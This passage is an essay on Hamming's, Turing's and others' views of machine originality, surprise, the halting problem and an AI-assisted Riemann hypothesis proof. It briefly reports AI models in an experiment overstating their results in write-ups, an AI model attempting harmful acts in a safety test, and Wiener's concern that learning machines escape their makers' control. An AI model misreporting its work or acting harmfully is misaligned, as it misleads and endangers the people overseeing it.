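Hamming himself gives the objector a better reply when he suggests that thinking may lie in how something is done. His example, at the end of chapter 7, is multiplying two three-digit numbers, where a child, Hamming and a computer all get the same answer. When he watches a child learning to do it, he feels that the child is thinking. When he does it himself, it feels more like "conditioned responses", and when a computer does it, he does not feel that it is thinking at all.

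If this is right, it can be reasonable to change one's mind about a machine after learning its method. The example applies to people too. Hamming rates his own multiplication below the child's, so a person who has fully mastered a method may be doing little more than following a rote process.

He makes a similar point about chess. Programs of his time examined millions of positions a second, while human players reported looking at 50 to 100 at most before a move. He says such programs often solve a problem "by volume of computations" rather than by insight, and adds, "whatever 'insight' means!" Researchers had taken up games to study human thought, and he complains that they ended up caring only about winning.

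The triangle proof shows that the same proof can be reached in very different ways. Minsky thought his machine's originality came from its ignorance. A person finds it silly to give one triangle two names and treat it as two triangles, but the machine worked only with some logical relations between the parts of triangles, so nothing steered it away from this step. Pappus presumably knew he was comparing a triangle with itself and saw that the argument still worked.

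However, Hamming does not say how to tell which ways of doing something count as thinking. He has only his feelings as he watches, and he cannot see what goes on in the child's head. He also notices that skeptics rely on results as much as enthusiasts do. He says many people were confident that they, but not machines, could think, because machines had not yet produced the required results. New results could therefore weaken that confidence.

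### Why newness is not enough

If originality only meant producing something new, computers would have had it from the start. Hamming had watched Max Mathews and John Pierce make music with computers at Bell Laboratories. At first people supplied the notes, and the computer calculated the height of the sound wave at each moment. Later the computer also composed, following rules of composition and using random numbers wherever the rules left a choice. A piece made this way is very likely to be new. Hamming thought computers could by then produce any sound a recording can hold, so the only remaining question was "what sounds are worth producing".

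Chapter 25, on creativity, has a purer example. A friend told Hamming that he would like to do something original with a computer, something nobody had ever done. Hamming told him to multiply two random ten-digit numbers. There are 9 × 10⁹ ten-digit numbers, so the number of pairs, if the order does not matter, is about

(9 × 10⁹)² ÷ 2 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹

A year has about 3 × 10¹⁶ nanoseconds, so a computer doing one multiplication per nanosecond would need more than 1,000 years to multiply every possible pair. A pair chosen at random has therefore almost certainly never been multiplied before. The friend was not pleased, though Hamming says the friend would gladly have settled for finding the largest known prime number. Unlike the random product, a record of that kind takes great effort or a remarkable coincidence.

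Hamming concludes that creativity must include value, then asks, "value to whom?" Only a few people may be able to appreciate a new theorem, and Gregor Mendel's experiments with peas, which founded genetics, were ignored until 1900. Hamming therefore does not require a creative work to be appreciated widely or immediately.

Hamming also suggests that creativity involves "usefully" putting together things that people had not seen as related. How far apart they seemed beforehand may matter most, and the work itself can be easy. He once applied least squares, a standard method of fitting a formula to data, to a problem in magnetics, and thought the result too slight to publish. A physicist friend told him to publish it because it was new in that field. The friend's own most requested paper had applied ordinary circuit analysis to solid-state physics. Hamming admits that he cannot say what the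 word "creativity" means.

Pappus's proof meets these standards fairly well. It applies a rule about two triangles to a single triangle, which most people who knew the rule had not thought to do, and it replaces a complicated argument with a short one. Minsky's version was new to him, although the proof already existed.

A recent experiment by the research group Epoch AI also required something both new and valuable. It tested whether AI models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The researchers' method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models being tested had never seen the paper on this method, so rediscovering it would also have counted as a success, much as Minsky's proof was a discovery for him.

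OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain in performance, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, even though the experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Producing a training method that nobody had tried would have been easy, just as it is easy to multiply two random numbers, but the models had trouble finding one worth using. Their write-ups also overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

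## What programmers cannot foresee, and whether anything is logically new

Late in chapter 7, Hamming distinguishes logical novelty from psychological novelty. The product of two random ten-digit numbers is psychologically new, because almost certainly nobody has seen it before, but it is not logically new, because the rules of arithmetic already determine it. He says that machines do not produce logical novelty when they are working properly, but they certainly produce psychological novelty, because "programmers are constantly being surprised" by what their own programs do.

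The distinction lets Hamming accept the slogan's first claim and reject its second. A computer's program and data determine what it does, but the programmer may have no idea what that will be.

The philosopher Carl Hempel made much the same distinction in *On the Nature of Mathematical Truth* (1945). He wrote that a theorem asserts nothing objectively new compared with the postulates it is derived from, though it may be psychologically new to people who had not noticed that the postulates contained it. Hamming names no source for his distinction, and the similar wording is not evidence that he took it from Hempel.

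### Whether people do any better

Hamming then asks whether people can produce logical novelty. He says their reports of their great discoveries often show that past experience led them to the result. He leaves open whether logical novelty is possible at all. Turing (1950) had given a similar answer to the complaint that machines never do anything really new. He asked who could be certain that their own original work had not grown from a seed planted by teaching, or come from following well-known general principles.

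Hamming's argument is somewhat hasty here, because experience can lead someone to a discovery without implying it. An astronomer may know from her training where to point a telescope, but her training does not imply that she will find a comet there. If she does find one, the discovery is logically new relative to what she knew before. However, a computer attached to the telescope could report the same comet, and its report would be just as new relative to its program.

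If the starting point includes everything that reaches an observer from outside, the astronomer's report may follow from hers, just as the computer's report follows from its program and the image it received. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out that nothing really new happens in a universe where the laws of nature fix every event, although people in it can still be surprised. That the computer's report follows from its starting point is therefore no objection to Hamming's comparison with people, as long as the same starting point applies to both.

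Mathematics is a clearer case because a proof does not depend on observation. Hamming says that once the postulates, definitions and logic are in place, everything else in mathematics is only psychologically novel. He warns readers not to conclude that psychological novelty is trivial.

In chapter 23, Hamming describes an old proof, in Euclid's style, of the absurd claim that every triangle has two equal sides. The proof looks sound because the drawing puts the meeting point of two lines inside the triangle when it is really outside. To deal with such errors, the mathematician David Hilbert added postulates about betweenness and intersection, which Euclid had left out. Euclid had therefore not rigorously proved any theorem that needed them, but according to Hamming, none of the 467 or so theorems turned out to be false.

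Hamming concluded that this happened because Hilbert had picked his postulates to preserve theorems he already believed, and that Euclid had done the same. Hamming said that if a visitor showed him that Cauchy's theorem, a standard result in advanced calculus, could not be derived from the usual assumptions, he would be interested but would tell the visitor to get new assumptions.

By Hamming's definition, a postulate is logically new if the existing ones do not imply it. He does not connect the two chapters in this way, and he could reply that experience also led mathematicians to the new postulate. Nothing in his argument rules out a program proposing such a postulate.

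### What surprise is evidence of

Turing thought the best variant of Lovelace's objection was that a machine can never "take us by surprise", because he could test it against his own experience. He said machines often surprised him because he worked out what to expect in a hurry, perhaps assuming that the voltage would be the same in two places, and had forgotten the assumption by the time he ran the experiment.

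He traced the objection to the false belief that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it holds that fact. He said this assumption is often useful, but leads people to think there is no merit in merely working out consequences. In Hamming's terms, these people overlook psychological novelty.

In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a 1951 BBC talk, Turing went further. He agreed that a machine can only do what people order it to do, since anything else would be a mechanical fault. But they don't have to understand what their orders will lead to, just as someone who plants a seed doesn't have to understand germination. If a program did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, Turing was inclined to say that the machine "had originated something", rather than that the behavior was implicit in the program and all the originality was human. Hamming, more cautiously, accepts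 that the behavior was implicit and asks whether human discoveries are any different.

Turing expected critics to reply that his surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and was no credit to the machine. He answered that being surprised takes just as much of a creative act when a person or a book causes the surprise.

In *Creativity, the Turing test, and the (better) Lovelace test* (2001), Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed the test described in the previous section as an improvement on Turing's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they called Turing's answer to Lovelace "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst. Computers do unintended things because people are not clever or careful enough, or because the hardware occasionally fails, but in the three researchers' view this does not amount to originating anything.

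Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, also argues that many surprises are trivial, because people can store and process only so much data. She holds that surprise is not necessary for originality, since an unrecognized artist may break with accepted norms and surprise nobody. Surprise is not sufficient either, in her view, because someone who follows instructions to the letter may astonish an audience if the instructions were designed to. An attentive mother cannot predict her toddler's everyday behavior, but people do not necessarily call the toddler original.

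These critics are right that surprise is weak evidence of originality. Most of what a pocket calculator displays would surprise a person who cannot do arithmetic. But the slogan also includes the claim that programmers know what their programs will do. A surprised programmer is a counterexample to that claim, even if the surprise came only from ignorance.

The Encyclopedia's own reply is that people originate something in nearly every conversation, because they produce new sentences that suit the circumstances. It left open whether computers could do this. Chatbots now do it routinely, but Delacroix would not count this as originating something. She requires the result to have a future, for example by giving rise to a new artistic or intellectual practice.

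### Three reasons why the author cannot know

Turing blamed his surprises on haste, but even a careful programmer often cannot tell what a program will do, for three separate reasons.

One obstacle to foresight is the number of possibilities. Samuel estimated that exploring every path through a game of checkers would involve perhaps 10⁴⁰ choices of moves, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three choices per nanosecond. A programmer can therefore know the rules of checkers perfectly and still not know everything that follows from them. This is a practical limit, and people can sometimes get around it. The 2007 proof that perfect play leads to a draw did not involve following every path.

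Programmers may also fail to foresee a result because it depends on data they have never seen, such as the games that set the weights in Samuel's program. Without those games, Samuel could not have predicted the weights even with a faster computer. Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it, though the teacher might still be able to predict its behavior to some extent.

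Turing also saw that a learning machine can seem paradoxical, because rules that completely describe how it will react, whatever happens to it, should never change. He answered that the basic rules do stay the same, and that learning changes only some less ambitious, temporary ones. He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. Samuel's program used a fixed method to correct its temporary weights.

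People who see only a program's output are less able to predict it than the program's author. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the results to predict the output for an untried number. Turing could have worked it out by hand because he had the program.

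The last reason is a theorem that Turing proved in the 1930s, now known as the unsolvability of the halting problem. No general procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt or run forever. In its usual modern form, the proof goes like this:

1. Suppose that such a procedure exists and always gives the right answer.
2. Someone could then use it to write a program, D, that reads the text of any program and finds out whether that program would halt if it were given its own text. If the answer is yes, D runs forever. If the answer is no, D halts.
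3. Now give D its own text. If the procedure predicts that D will halt, D runs forever. If it predicts that D will run forever, D halts.
4. The procedure is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

The theorem rules out a single method that can determine, for every program, whether it will halt. Running the program is no substitute, because someone who has waited a year for it to halt cannot tell whether it will halt tomorrow. Some programs are still easy to judge, such as one that only prints a word and stops. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has.

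Even a short program can pose this problem. Mathematicians know how to write one that checks the whole numbers in turn and halts only if one of them disproves the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. A competent programmer could understand every line, but nobody knew whether the program would ever halt until a proof of the hypothesis in November 2026 showed that it would not.

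Hamming never mentions this theorem in his three chapters on AI, and relies instead on the experience of being surprised. He comes closest in chapter 23, where he discusses Gödel's theorem, a related result that any reasonably rich system of symbols contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. His subject there is what systems of symbols can do rather than what programmers can foresee. He takes Gödel's theorem as a sign that there may be many things ordinary computers cannot handle, and speculates that human language may have developed its shifting meanings to escape the same limit.

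### Random numbers

Random numbers make a program's result harder to predict, since nobody can work them out in advance. They do not free the machine from physical causes. Hamming asks where random numbers, for machines or people, could come from "except the material world of molecules". A program that uses them still produces what follows from its instructions and its input, which now includes the random numbers.

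He also discusses the claim that a truly random source contains all knowledge. This claim is a version of the story that monkeys hitting typewriter keys at random would eventually type all the books in the British Museum, in the order they stand on the shelves. By the same logic, the next theory of physics will turn up in random noise sooner or later, and someone only has to write a program that recognizes it.

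Hamming accepts the logic but raises two practical objections. First, the wait is far too long. With 26 letters and a space, for example, there are 27⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10⁵⁷, possible lines of 40 characters. A machine that typed a billion random lines a second would take about 6 × 10⁴⁰ years, on average, to produce a particular one. Second, people cannot always recognize information even when they see it.

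Turing gave an example to which neither objection applies. Suppose someone wants a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. They can try the numbers in order or pick them at random, and will soon reach 81, since 8 + 1 = 9 and 9² = 81. Random choice works here because there are few candidates and each takes only a moment to check. Turing recommended a random element for learning machines, but said in his BBC talk that it would not solve the main problem of how to program a machine to think.

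### A proof that nobody had found

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026), the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the communities certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks.

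In Hamming's terms, the result is not logically new. The Lean check confirmed that it follows from accepted axioms, so those axioms had always implied it. But for 167 years, mathematicians who knew the axioms had failed to find a proof. This clearly illustrates both the fallacy Turing described and Hamming's warning that psychological novelty is not trivial.

Lean also removed one of the difficulties with the monkeys, because a computer could recognize a correct proof. The difficulty of finding one remained, since nobody could have produced millions of lines of proof by typing at random. Alpöge and Claude had to work out which possibilities to pursue. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Hamming's distinction does not help to divide the credit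 between them, because the proof would have been just as lacking in logical novelty if Alpöge had found all of it alone.

### Unforeseen strategies and unforeseen situations

Wiener drew a safety warning from the same facts. In 1960 he rejected the saying that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it, partly because people took it to mean they could always step in and change what the machine was doing. He argued that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations, and that this can make them both effective and dangerous.

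Wiener's evidence included checkers programs like Samuel's. He said they showed originality in their unforeseen tactics and even in the weights they learned, and had therefore escaped "the completely effective control" of the person who made them. That is a strong description of a program whose goal Samuel had fixed. But Wiener's warning depends more on speed than on originality. He allowed that people may always be able to understand a machine's behavior eventually, but they may do so only after it has finished, like a driver who reacts too late to avoid a wall.

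He also worried about the goals people give machines. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before anyone realized it should have stopped six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might win on points at the cost of national survival if the rules for victory did not match what the country wanted. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that an AI model had attempted harmful acts in a test. Its developer did not want this behavior, and no harm resulted.

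Wiener feared that a learning machine would adopt a strategy nobody had foreseen. Hamming was concerned instead that leaders would misjudge what machines can do, and that robots would stick to their routines and fail when something unexpected happened. "A routine response to nonroutine situations can spell disaster," he wrote. On a warship, for example, objects fall to the deck through accident, carelessness or battle damage, and a robot has more trouble stepping over them than a person does. He suggested running the robots on rails from the ceiling.

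When students said they did not want machines to control their lives, Hamming asked whether they objected to traffic lights. He did not warn that machines might escape human control.

Hamming did, however, see a difficulty close to Wiener's point about goals. Some software researchers wanted to prove programs correct as mathematicians prove theorems. He saw some value in this but thought they claimed too much, because many important programming problems "cannot be defined sharply enough" for a proof. In such cases, he said, the finished program ends up defining the problem.
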